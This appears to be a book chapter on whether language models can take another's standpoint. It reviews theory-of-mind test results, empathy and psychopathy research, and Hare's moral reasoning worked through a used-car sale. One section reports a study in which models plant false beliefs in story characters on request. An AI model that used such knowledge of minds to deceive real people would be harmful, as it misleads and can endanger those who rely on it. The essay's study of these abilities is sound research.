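His critics concentrate on the fourth row of the table. Psychologists distinguish competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it on a particular occasion). Like the three-year-olds Bloom and German discuss, a language model might be able to reason about beliefs and yet fail the transparent-bag task because it misses some other step.

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, added one clause at a time to find the missing step. They used fourteen stories about mislabelled transparent containers, each with two possible answers, and collected twenty answers per story from each model. In one, a container of ice cream is labelled "jam", and Anna finds it and reads the label. GPT-4 chose the real contents 20% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

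Calling the container "see-through" left the score at 20%, and so did adding that anyone could see inside it. The score rose to 40% when the story said that Anna looks at the container after reading the label, and to 90% when it said that she looks at it and recognises what is inside. That last change raised GPT-3.5's score only to 54%.

The extra sentence might have helped for another reason, such as putting more words between the label and the question. To test this, Pi and colleagues tried a version in which Anna recognises what the label says, and GPT-4 scored 27%. It scored 56% on a version in which she "visualizes" the contents, which mentions her mind without telling the reader what she knows. Length and mental vocabulary explain some, but not most, of the improvement.

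This result is a problem for a crude version of the shortcut view. If GPT-4 had only been applying the rule that people believe labels, it should have followed the label in every version. Pi and colleagues conclude that the models do more than match patterns but fall short of robust, human-like theory of mind.

The result is also a problem for the models' defenders. Kosinski had suggested that models fail such items because they don't grasp what transparency implies, and Keller and Eisenmann similarly describe the missing steps as implications of a "world-model". But spelling out what transparency means didn't help GPT-4. It failed to infer that Anna, who was looking at the ice cream, knew it was ice cream. That inference is about Anna rather than about transparency, and understanding that people learn things by seeing them is usually considered part of theory of mind. The sentence that did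 lead GPT-4 to the right answer also comes close to giving it away.

### More stories, and reasoning in writing

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested the variants more systematically in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its questioner. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each scored 18.8% on the transparent containers, a result Pi and colleagues later roughly reproduced. In one example from *Clever Hans*, ChatGPT solved a story in which Natalie is out of the room when Michal moves her ring, but failed the easier version in which Natalie's belief is true. Shapira and colleagues think it failed probably because it had seen too many Sally-Anne stories.

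In *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024), Melanie Sclar and colleagues used a program to search for stories that models would get wrong. On some of the resulting sets, GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0%. These scores prove that the weak spots exist, but they give little indication of how often a model would fail on stories that weren't selected for difficulty.

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, instead fixed the kinds of change beforehand. They wrote seven basic stories by hand, altered them in up to ten ways and produced 1,088 questions. Five of the changes come from Ullman, and the new ones include a known trickster who gives false information, an object that changes by itself, and a clue about what somebody likes. In one story, Esther finds a gift box that holds liquorice, with a card from her parents, who are sure she will like what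 is inside. She has told them that the only sweet she likes is chocolate truffles, so she should expect truffles.

The tests covered six models from 2023 and 2024, all free to download. When the models did not write out their reasoning, they averaged 67% on the unaltered stories, 39% when the container was transparent and 33% when "in" was changed to "on". Adding irrelevant details did not lower the average score. Llama-3-70B got every unaltered item right but only 43% of the items with transparent containers and 20% of those with the changed preposition.

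Nickel and colleagues then told the models to write down the character's belief after each sentence before answering. This raised the average score to 90% on unaltered stories and from 36% to 61% on the trickster stories. But it lowered the score on several other kinds of story, including those with an unreadable label (from 35% to 27%) and the gift box (from 38% to 26%). The researchers suggest that writing out steps can weaken the influence of an early detail that everything afterwards depends on, such as the fact that the character can't read.

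The written steps also help to show what went wrong. Models with correct steps tended to answer correctly, and models with faulty steps tended to fail, which suggests that the steps contributed to the answers rather than justifying them afterwards. However, the evidence for any single kind of change is limited, because the percentages for individual models move in jumps of about seven to thirteen points, so each probably rests on only eight to fourteen answers.

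### The effect of the word "thinks"

The changes so far alter the facts of the story, but three studies from 2026 found that models' answers also depend on the wording of the question when the facts stay the same. All three used a set of 192 short passages from an earlier experiment with people. In one passage, David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is either out buying snacks or watching her. The passage ends with one of two unfinished sentences, "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The answer should depend on whether David saw the move, and it should be the same for both sentences.

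In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested seventeen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The pattern is clearest in OLMo 2 13B, from the Allen Institute for AI. These are its scores after its main training on text, before its developers trained it to follow instructions.

| What David saw | Correct with "thinks" | Correct with "goes to get" |
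|---|---|---|
| He missed the move | 94% | 54% |
| He watched the move | 19% | 90% |

When the question asks what David "thinks", this model mostly answers that the wine is in the garage, whether or not David saw the wine being moved out of it. That answer is right in the false-belief stories, where he didn't see the move, but wrong in the true-belief control, where he did. A researcher who used only false-belief stories, and asked only what David thinks, would wrongly conclude that the model had nearly mastered the task.

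This has a plausible linguistic explanation. People who know that the wine is in the fridge, and know that David knows it too, normally say that David *knows* it is there. They tend to say "David thinks" when they are unsure or believe he is wrong. A model trained on ordinary text could therefore learn that "thinks" often signals a mistake. This is a real and useful pattern in English, but the model can't infer from it what this particular David saw.

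Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested whether the word "thinks" itself causes the answers. They compared the internal activity of a smaller OLMo 2 model on pairs of passages that differed only in whether the last sentence used "thinks". They then added or subtracted that difference in the model's activity on other passages. Adding it to "goes to get" passages improved the answers when David had missed the move and worsened them when he had watched it. Subtracting it from "thinks" passages improved the answers when David knew the truth. The association with the word therefore causes some of the answers, although the researchers say that genuine reasoning about beliefs could still be competing with it.

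They also checked that the passages were not in OLMo 2's training data, so the model could not have memorised the answers, though it could still have memorised the type of story. Larger models in their sample did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones, so scale did not solve the problem.

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the question about Mark in a new form. They asked where Marta thinks the wine is. Marta moved it to the fridge herself in every passage, so she can't be wrong. OLMo 2 13B nevertheless favoured the garage when the sentence used "thinks", and it leaned further towards the garage if David had missed the move, as though his ignorance had rubbed off on her. The model could usually name Marta as the person who had moved the wine. (It also tended to name her when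 the right answer was David, so that success may itself be partly a bias.)

Most everyday beliefs are true, so a model biased toward interpreting "she thinks" as "she is mistaken" would underestimate what people know. It might treat the used-car buyer who has read the mechanic's report as deceived about the brakes, when she had weighed the risk and decided to buy the car anyway.

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) compared 41 open-weight models with 613 people, who each read one passage. Like the models, people were more likely to name the old location when the sentence used "thinks", and the size of this effect put them almost exactly in the middle of the models. But they responded much more strongly than any model to what David had seen. People answered correctly 83% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the best models and 56% for the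 average one. Trott and colleagues infer that exposure to language could explain people's sensitivity to "thinks" but not all of their sensitivity to what others know. They tested none of the leading commercial models, which may well do better.

Models also have trouble recognizing a user's own false beliefs. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues had users state a false belief and then ask whether they held it. The right answer is yes, since the question is about the user's mind, but models often corrected the false claim instead. They did better when the same kind of false belief belonged to a third person. Developers train models to correct errors, which may explain some of this. But the user is often the person a model's answer affects most, and a model that corrects her without identifying what she believes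 has skipped the step that false-belief tests are supposed to measure.

### Reasoning models on newly written variants

Most of the models in these experiments are not trained to reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tests some that are. Newer models may have been trained on the 2023 variants, so the researchers wrote new stories on the same principles, replacing the popcorn and chocolate with children's toys in a Nike shoe box and the cat with a flower. They scored seven stories with two questions each, marking both the answer and the reasoning behind it. The table gives the average of the two marks, where 1 is fully correct.

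| Story | Claude, reasoning | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini | Claude, not reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through shoe box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Road sign the driver cannot read | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Friend says to ignore the label | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| He filled and labelled the box himself | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Flower moved from a clear bag to an aquarium | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
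| Flower moved from on top of a chest to on top of a suitcase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Caller says he will move the flower | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

On five of the seven stories, the reasoning models did well, and Claude did better with reasoning than without. Without reasoning, Claude first answered that a man who had put toys in a shoe box and labelled it himself would believe his own false label. When the researchers asked why, it reversed its answer. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that the ability was already there and that reasoning makes a model more likely to reach the right answer. If so, older models were brittle more because they failed to use the ability than because they lacked it.

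However, fourteen questions are very few, and the two stories that nearly every model got wrong are the ones in which the object is in plain view. The researchers argue that these changes are trivial only to someone who can picture the room. A person imagines walking in and seeing the flower on the suitcase, while a model that works in words has to infer from "on" that the flower is visible.

That may be right, but Claude's summary of its reasoning about the suitcase also matches what the shortcut view predicts. Claude listed the events correctly, called the story a classic false-belief task, and concluded that the man would go to the chest because he didn't know the flower had moved. However, unlike Ullman's story, this one doesn't say that the character looks around the room, so "on the chest" is a defensible answer to where he thinks the flower is at the moment he opens the door.

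Difficulty with transparency alone can't explain the pattern, since every reasoning model solved the first question about the see-through shoe box. In that story, though, the reader is told that you can see what is inside, whereas in the aquarium story the reader has to work that out. The difference resembles what Pi and colleagues found in GPT-4, and their method of adding one clause at a time would be a good test of the visualisation hypothesis. If a model still chose the chest after reading that the man looks around and notices the suitcase, a failure to picture the room could hardly be the reason.

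De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a reworded Sally-Anne test on which reasoning models did less well. OpenAI's o1-preview got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 36% of the true-belief ones, and o3-mini at its highest effort got 99.5% and 28.5%. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, got only 38.5% of the false-belief questions right but 80.5% of the true-belief ones. Always naming the object's first location would score 100% on false-belief questions and 0% on true-belief ones, so on this test some reasoning models came closer than GPT-4o to answering by rote. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may not share the problem.

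Results on longer conversations are more encouraging. FANToM, a test that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2023, consists of small talk between several people who come and go, followed by questions about who knows what. Under its strictest scoring, a model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers every question about the participants' knowledge correctly. GPT-4 scored 12.3% in 2023, compared with 87.5% for people. In a June 2026 rerun on a fifth of the test, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% and three other recent models scored above 60%. A model relying on a shortcut tied to one familiar plot would score poorly on this measure, because the questions test the same knowledge in several ways.

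Some of the remaining errors are basic. In one conversation, a man describes his volunteer work in Ecuador before another man joins, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if the newcomer had heard about it. Other errors come from the test itself. In one item, Collin explains a family tradition while Elena is present. Elena leaves, Nina arrives, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina hasn't heard about the tradition. The model answered that he believes she has, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. That is arguably the better answer. The rerun used a different grading method from the 2023 study that supplied the human score, so the gap of twenty points is approximate.

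The human scores matter for the perturbation results too. Ullman reports no human answers to his variants, and Nickel and colleagues list the lack of a human comparison as a limitation. Adults can reason about beliefs, yet they got about one in six of the wine-and-fridge passages wrong and found the true-belief versions somewhat harder than the false-belief ones. The models' answer that the man would go to the chest for his flower would be strong evidence of a shortcut if almost no adults made the same mistake, but weak evidence if many did.

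## The view that taking another's standpoint requires concern or feeling

Philosophers and psychologists who hold this view think that taking another person's standpoint requires caring what happens to her, or at least feeling something in response to her situation. They consider this different from knowing what she believes, however exactly, so a model that got every altered story right would still not satisfy them.

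People who hold this view give three reasons, which discussions of AI often conflate. The first is that knowing about a harm doesn't by itself motivate anyone to prevent it. The second is that nobody can grasp what a harm is like without feeling. The third is that a being with nothing at stake can't take a vulnerable person's standpoint. Each reason needs its own test, because evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

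### Where concern comes from in people

The psychologist Martin Hoffman, in *Empathy and Moral Development* (2000), describes empathy as a feeling that suits someone else's situation better than one's own. Its earliest forms, such as newborns crying when they hear another newborn cry, need no theory of mind. In one of Hoffman's examples, a toddler fetches his own mother to comfort a crying friend, although the friend's mother is also there. He is upset on his friend's behalf but assumes that what soothes him will soothe anybody. As he learns that other people have minds of their own, some of his distress turns into sympathy, and he gets better at helping. On this account, theory of mind is important because it lets the child work out whose mother to fetch, but he wanted to help before he could do that.

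The psychologist C. Daniel Batson studied which sort of imagining produces concern. In *Perspective Taking* (1997), he and two colleagues had students listen to a recorded interview with a young woman in serious need. They told some students to listen objectively, some to imagine how she felt, and others to imagine how they would feel in her place. Both kinds of imagining raised what Batson calls empathic concern, meaning feelings such as sympathy and compassion. But the students who imagined themselves in her place also felt more personal distress, meaning they were upset and troubled on their own account.

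This difference matters because a distressed person can get relief by looking away. Batson had already used that fact in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981). Students watched a woman called Elaine apparently receiving electric shocks, and the experimenter offered them the chance to take her place. Some believed Elaine's values and interests were like their own, which Batson expected to increase their concern for her. Some could leave after two of her ten trials, while others had to watch them all. The table gives the share who offered to swap.

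| How Elaine seemed to the student | The student could leave early | The student had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Unlike her | 18% | 64% |
| Like her | 91% | 82% |

Students who felt little kinship with Elaine mostly helped when helping was the only way to stop watching. The others helped even when they could have left, which suggests that they wanted to end Elaine's suffering and not just their own discomfort. Each figure is based on only eleven students. Robert Cialdini and other critics have argued that people may help someone like Elaine because they partly see themselves in her, in which case they aren't helping purely for her sake. Still, researchers can look for concern in the same way, by making it easy to escape and seeing whether the help continues.

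### Knowing about a harm and being moved by it

Currie (2026), in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, quotes the primatologist Frans de Waal's version of the argument about motivation. Knowing what somebody needs makes it possible to help her in the right way, but de Waal thinks such help would be hard to explain without an emotional push. The car seller who taps the service sticker has this knowledge but no emotional push to help.

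The usual real example is psychopathy, a personality disorder that combines callousness and lack of remorse with impulsiveness and, often, charm and a talent for manipulation. Researchers usually diagnose it in prisoners, using a checklist scored out of 40, on which 30 or more counts as psychopathic. If psychopaths understand other minds as well as anyone and still hurt people, then understanding other minds isn't what keeps most people from hurting others.

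Two small studies seem to show that people with little concern for others can still infer their thoughts and feelings. Blair (1996), in *Theory of Mind in the Psychopath*, gave an advanced story-based test to 25 psychopathic inmates and 25 other inmates, and the groups did not differ. Richell, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Theory of mind and psychopathy*, showed men photographs of only a person's eyes and asked which of four words, such as "dispirited" or "bored", described what the person was thinking or feeling. The 19 psychopathic inmates averaged 23.9 out of 36 and the 18 controls averaged 26.3, a difference that was not statistically significant.

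Richell and colleagues' study is too small to support their conclusion that psychopathic people have no general impairment in theory of mind. The 2.4-point gap between the psychopathic men and the controls wasn't significant, but it is about half a standard deviation, and a study of 37 men would miss a real gap of that size roughly two times in three. Also, 42% of the psychopathic men scored at or below the average of an earlier autistic sample, compared with 17% of the controls, although this difference wasn't significant either.

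Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, pooled 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse on theory-of-mind tasks, with a correlation of −0.126. (In samples from prisons and psychiatric institutions alone, the correlation was −0.107 and not significant.) The typical study had little more than a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect this small, so the earlier null results are unsurprising.

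A correlation of that size accounts for less than 2% of the variation in scores, so it seems too weak to explain the callousness. Song and colleagues note that the corresponding correlation for schizophrenia is about 0.5, and callousness is not a defining feature of schizophrenia. The argument about motivation therefore still holds, even though the correction shows that psychopaths don't have perfect theory of mind.

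One newer result points in the opposite direction from the pooled one, but it needs to be replicated. Gillespie and Abu-Akel, in *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors* (2025), showed 92 healthy adults a fifteen-minute film about four friends having dinner and asked what the characters thought and felt. People who scored higher on a scale of meanness made fewer mistakes. However, the average meanness score was 44 out of a possible 57, which is oddly high for a sample of mostly young women with no psychiatric history.

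A more serious complication is that in nearly all of these tests, researchers tell people to think about someone's mind. Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers (2018) studied what psychopathic inmates do without that instruction. Neuroscience News' *Psychopaths’ Disregard for Others is Not Automatic* describes their computer game, in which inmates did a task either from their own viewpoint or from that of an avatar dressed as a prisoner. In the standard version of this task, the avatar stands in a room with dots on the walls, and the player counts the dots that he or the avatar can see. Most people are slower to count the dots they see themselves when the avatar would see a different number, because the avatar's view interferes even though it is irrelevant.

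The psychopathic inmates mostly lacked that interference. They could still answer for the avatar when asked to, and their own view then interfered with their answers about as much as it did for other inmates. Song and colleagues report that the study compared 22 psychopathic men with 28 controls. Men who showed less of the automatic interference also had more assault charges. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (Chang, Tillem and colleagues, 2021), a review from Baskin-Sommers's group, likewise concludes from the wider literature that psychopathic people can consider others' mental states when a task calls for it but tend not to do so spontaneously.

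If that is right, psychopathy is a weaker example than it seemed. These men may hurt people partly because the victim's point of view doesn't come to mind, which would be a failure of applied theory of mind rather than, or as well as, a failure of concern. But indifference might equally explain the failure, since people pay less attention to what they don't care about, and a correlation with assault charges doesn't show which came first. Researchers also disagree about what the dot task measures, because an avatar facing one wall might just draw the eye to that wall, as an arrow would.

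### Planting beliefs on request

Language models can also use knowledge of other minds without any sign of concern. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual theory-of-mind task. The model receives a list of beliefs that the characters should end up with and must produce them by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. For instance, to make Liam wrongly believe that a coffee machine is in the kitchen, the model can let him see it there, send him out and then move it. Some goals involve beliefs about beliefs, and some tasks combine up to three such goals.

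The researchers also turned each task into an ordinary test, in which the model read a finished story and answered questions about it. The results below, calculated from their counts, cover the 440 tasks that included a false belief.

| Model | Answered every question about the story | Produced the required beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
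| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | Under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

Forty people who had passed two easy qualifying tasks did the same tasks as the models by clicking and dragging. They scored between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Their results varied less than GPT-5's across settings such as a hospital or a wedding reception, which may mean that GPT-5 relied more on associations with particular words. Answers to questions are a poor guide to the ability to act. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the questions but planted the right beliefs only about a third of the time.

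Models and people both found true beliefs easier to produce than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment, but it is a weak one, because giving someone a false belief requires hiding something from them, which makes the task harder for any agent, honest or not. The results don't suggest that the models were reluctant, and they don't suggest malice either, since the goals came without reasons and no character stood to lose by being wrong. The researchers say they have no evidence about when a model would pursue such a goal. The study does show that a model can use knowledge of what someone will believe to pursue whatever goal it is given, which is the separation of knowledge from motive that we would expect from de Waal's argument.

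The argument shows that knowing about a harm isn't enough to make someone give weight to another person's good. In human beings, the additional thing needed is usually a feeling, but the argument doesn't establish that only a feeling could play this role, though its defenders sometimes want it to.

### Whether a harm makes sense without feeling

Some defenders of the view think that a being without feelings would lack part of the knowledge too. Currie discusses the philosopher Olivia Bailey's idea of "humane understanding", in which a person makes sense of another's emotion by feeling something in response to it. Currie adds that emotional concepts may be unusual in that a being incapable of emotion might be unable to understand them at all. If so, a model could write fluently about grief without understanding the concept.

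*The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* (2007) applies this claim to psychopathy, stating flatly that the psychopath cannot simulate emotions he cannot experience. Richell and colleagues cite evidence that psychopathic people have particular trouble recognising fearful and sad faces, as one would expect if they feel little fear or sadness themselves. But Song and colleagues point to a later meta-analysis in which the trouble extended to other emotions. If people fail to recognise an emotion because they cannot feel it, their mistakes should cluster around the emotions they feel least.

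Studies of pain are more revealing, because psychopathic people do feel pain. Scientific American's *Inside the Mind of a Psychopath* describes an experiment in which psychopathic prisoners showed considerable activity in the insula, a brain region involved in emotion, when they looked at photographs of painful events. The researchers guessed that the men were imagining the pain as their own. In another study, inmates high in psychopathy reacted less when told to imagine the pain happening to someone else. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 inmates, 37 of them highly psychopathic, and likewise report that imagining another person in pain did not evoke empathy.

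*Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* (2024) reports a similar pattern outside prison. A hundred female undergraduates viewed pictures of injuries while imagining either themselves or another person as the victim. More callous students had a weaker brain response only when imagining the other person. This kind of response is associated with sustained attention to things that matter to the viewer.

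Batson's distinction applies here too. Someone may know from her own experience what an injury feels like and still not respond to someone else's. So neither being able to feel the harm nor being able to describe it is sufficient for concern.

Taking another's standpoint may not require having felt what they feel. An obstetrician who has never given birth lacks a kind of knowledge that her patients have, and she can't get it from reading. But she can learn how bad the pain is, how long it lasts, what makes it worse and what women later wish somebody had told them. Most of what she needs to treat a patient considerately is of this sort, and she can learn it from testimony. Language models have been trained on an enormous amount of such testimony.

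Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argue in *In Principle Obstacles for Empathic AI* (2022) that empathy in medicine depends on emotion, so no technical improvement would let AI replace a doctor's or nurse's empathy, though a machine might become good at the cognitive part. One of their reasons is that a doctor who worries along with her patient may notice a hesitation she would otherwise have missed, and the patient may tell her more because of her concern. This argument is more promising than the claim that no one can understand grief without having felt it, but it depends on how feeling affects attention, which can be tested. If a system without feelings noticed as many hesitations and patients confided in it as much, this reason for requiring feeling would no longer hold. Montemayor and his co-authors have other reasons, including that patients deserve real care and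 not a pretence of it.

### Questionnaires and internal signals

Researchers have tried to measure feeling in models more directly. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave eleven models psychological tests of cognitive and affective empathy between June and November 2024. On a multiple-choice test about which emotion a situation would produce, GPT-4o got 80% right, compared with 71% for 118 psychology students. Three models had perfect scores on a set of stories involving things such as white lies and double bluffs, though the human comparison groups were children. On a test using photographs of eyes, GPT-4o did about as well as people, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 40%, compared with 67% for the human group.

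But the models scored far below students on affective empathy. On the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which asks people how often they react in certain ways to others' feelings, students averaged about 44.5. GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12. Five of the other models scored zero. Williams and Rosman think the gap reflects a fundamental limitation, which is that models have no genuine emotional experiences.

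The zeros are suspicious. The questionnaire has sixteen statements, each worth up to four points, and half of them describe indifference, so answering "never" to those earns full marks. Someone who had no reactions of any kind and answered "never" throughout would score 32. To score zero under correct scoring, a model would have had to answer that it *always* reacts callously. It seems more likely that the models declined to answer, or that the researchers added up the raw answers without reversing the callous items (their paper describes the score simply as a sum of the responses). In either case, a zero means that the model denied having feelings, not that it described itself as callous.

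Better scoring wouldn't remove the main difficulty, which is that a model's answers about its feelings depend on how its developers trained it to talk about itself. A company can train its model to disclaim emotion, and one that sells a companion chatbot can train it to claim emotion. Neither kind of training need change whether the model feels anything. Human self-reports are unreliable too, as Williams and Rosman acknowledge, but a person's answer may at least be caused by the feeling it describes. Nobody has established that a model's answers can be caused in this way. Answers that suit sceptics are equally weak evidence, including GPT's report, mentioned by Currie, that it is unable to act out of love or compassion.

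Examining a model's internal activity avoids relying on its self-reports. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) fed Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, 4,000 short descriptions of situations in which someone was afraid, furious, grateful or in one of seven other emotional states. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the emotion from the model's internal activity. At the best layer, the classifier was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A classifier given only which words each description contained was right 54.6% of the time. The model's internal activity therefore carries usable information about emotion, but vocabulary alone was enough to achieve most of that accuracy.

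While the model wrote a reply, it also gave the emotional words in a message 1.89 times as much attention (the weight a model places on earlier text) as the other words. The replies matched the sender's emotion less closely than the messages had, especially when the sender was angry or furious, but more closely when the sender was grateful.

Bollepally and colleagues use "affective empathy" to mean responding in a way that suits the other person's state, not sharing the feeling. A good reply to a furious customer is usually not furious, so the falling emotional match could be a sign of tact. Neither the classifier nor the attention figures bear on whether the model feels anything, since information about a feeling can be present without the feeling itself, as in a doctor's notes on a patient's fear. The researchers also caution that attention does not show what caused the reply, which would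 take experiments that alter the internal signals and observe the effect.

### Having something at stake

Some would object that even a model that had accurate knowledge of a harm and reliably acted to prevent it would have nothing at stake itself. On this view, people understand one another's claims because they share the risks of hunger, humiliation, bereavement and death. Currie argues that people cannot empathize with ChatGPT because it has no interests, no needs that anyone could meet and nothing that it values. Currie expressly leaves open whether a chatbot could take *our* perspective. Concluding that it could not would require the further premise that only a being with interests can take the standpoint of another being that has them.

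At most, the premise means that one must be able to fare well or badly in *some* way. It can't mean that both must face the same danger, since a judge who owns her house outright can consider what eviction would do to a tenant, and men can take account of the risks of pregnancy. Perhaps being able to fare well or badly matters because a being that has never been at risk doesn't know what it is like, or because it has no motive to care. But then the argument adds nothing to the two already discussed. A stake can also make matters worse. The seller who tapped the sticker kept quiet because he had the price of a car at stake.

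The psychologist Anat Perry gives an independent version of this view in *AI Will Never Convey the Essence of Human Empathy* (2023). She argues that another person's empathy is valuable to us partly because it takes effort. A friend who sits with you for an evening could have spent that limited time on someone else, so her attention is a sign of how much you matter to her. A program can produce equally sympathetic words for a million people at once. Her argument seems right, and it explains why a comforting message might lose its effect once the reader learns that a machine wrote it. However, the argument concerns what the recipient gets from empathy. The car buyer would no doubt like sincere concern, but first she needs the seller to take her safety into account, and he could do that without effort.

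### Concern without felt emotion

The most direct objection to this view is that something unfelt could serve the same function as concern. Batson's terms allow for this, because he separates the emotion of empathic concern from the motive it produces and calls a motive altruistic when its ultimate goal is to improve the other person's welfare. People come to have that goal through feeling, but a machine might conceivably come to have it in another way.

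His experiment with Elaine also suggests a test. An agent that protects somebody only as a means to another goal should stop when it can reach that goal more easily in another way. Researchers could vary whether anybody will see a language model's answer, whether the user has asked for consideration and whether the instructions reward it, and check whether the affected person's welfare still shapes the answer. If it does, that would be evidence of functional concern, a stable tendency to treat someone's welfare as an end.

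Someone who thinks perspective-taking requires feeling can reply that training gave the model this tendency because human raters liked it, so its real goal is approval. That may be true of a given model, but the origin of a motive doesn't determine its goal. Natural selection presumably gave people sympathy because it helped their ancestors leave descendants, yet a mother who comforts her child is not secretly aiming to leave descendants. People also help without emotion, as a tired nurse does at the end of a night shift. Hoffman might answer that the nurse's habits grew out of earlier feelings. If so, a caring disposition must have feeling somewhere in its history. The history of language models does include feeling, through the people who wrote their training text, but it is hard to say whether that is close enough.

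The other objection is that if taking someone's standpoint requires felt emotion by definition, and a system could behave identically with or without it, then no behavioural test could show whether a model takes anyone's standpoint. Answering the question would require a theory of consciousness rather than psychology. A defender of the view can accept this, since plenty of true things are hard to test, and we have other grounds for thinking that people feel, including that their bodies and brains are like our own. But she can then no longer cite the questionnaire scores and the clumsy replies as support. If she still wants to cite them, because she thinks feeling affects what an agent notices and does, she has to allow that a model might someday do those things as well as a person does.

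## The view that it requires only giving others' interests due weight

Other philosophers and psychologists regard moral perspective-taking as a way of judging. They think a decision-maker takes another person's standpoint when he gives that person's interests due weight, whatever he feels. Of the four candidate requirements, they keep representation, application and weight, and drop feeling.

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare worked out the most detailed version of this view in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He also thought that anyone who fully represents what another person wants will come to have a matching preference. If so, representing someone's interests and giving them weight might not be separate achievements.

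### Hare's procedure

Hare started from the meaning of "ought". He thought that anyone who sincerely accepts a moral judgement wants people to act on it (prescriptivity) and is committed to the same judgement about every exactly similar situation, whoever is in it (universalizability).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives an early example. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors jail their debtors. B can simply decide to jail A. But if B says that he *ought* to jail A, he has to accept that C ought to jail him, which he probably doesn't want. Hare thought the argument worked even if B had no debts, because B would still have to imagine being in A's position.

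Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Logic, Fact and Representation*, sets out the later procedure in detail. Applied to the man selling a car with a leaking brake line, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The seller asks whether he ought to sell the car without mentioning the leak. He recognises that a "yes" would also apply to an imagined case in which he is the buyer.
2. He finds out what the buyer believes, what she wants and what she stands to lose. Hare warned that imagination can't supply these facts, since people easily imagine preferences that others don't have.
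3. He represents to himself what the sale would be like if he were in her situation and had her beliefs, character and desires.
4. In doing so, he acquires a preference about what should happen in that imagined case, and it is as strong as hers.
5. He does the same for everyone else the sale affects.
6. He weighs all these preferences by their strength, as he would weigh two conflicting wishes of his own, and prescribes whatever wins.

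The third step requires the seller to do more than put himself in the buyer's place while keeping his own knowledge of cars. Rabinowicz (2009) remarks in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* that the seller has to take over "not just the shoes but also what they are sitting on".

### The car sale in numbers

Hare assumed that we can compare the strength of different people's preferences on one scale, which many philosophers doubt. If we grant this assumption, we can work through the sale with invented numbers. In the table, a positive number represents a preference for selling the car without a warning, and a negative number represents a preference against it.

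| Person | Preference given what they believe now | Preference if they knew about the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | +6 | +6 |
| Buyer | +3 | −5 |
| Buyer's daughter | 0 | −4 |
| Total | +9 | −3 |

The middle column shows what goes wrong if the seller counts only the preferences people have now. The buyer wants the sale to go ahead because she thinks the brakes are sound, and her daughter hasn't thought about them, so silence seems to suit everybody. Hare avoided this result by counting the preferences people would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly. The seller therefore needs to know that the buyer has a false belief. Otherwise he can't tell that her present preference is a poor guide to her interests.

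In the last column, the total is negative, so the procedure prescribes telling the buyer. If only the buyer and the seller counted, the total would be +1 and the seller could keep quiet. The daughter's interests reverse the verdict, although she takes no part in the conversation. (A real buyer would surely mind failing brakes much more than the seller wants his money. The numbers are close together to make the daughter's effect visible.)

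Adding up the column is harder to justify than it looks. The seller's original preference is about the actual sale, but his new ones are about imagined sales in which he is the buyer or her daughter. If he keeps quiet, he gets what he wants in the actual sale and frustrates none of his preferences about the imagined ones. Rabinowicz calls this the No-Conflict Problem.

Hare's own remedy was to have the seller test whether one of his preferences survives being extended to all the cases. That works for two people but not for three, because the seller weighs his +6 against the buyer's 5 in one imagined case and the daughter's 4 in the other, but never against both together. He would therefore conclude that he may keep quiet, although their combined 9 outweighs his 6.

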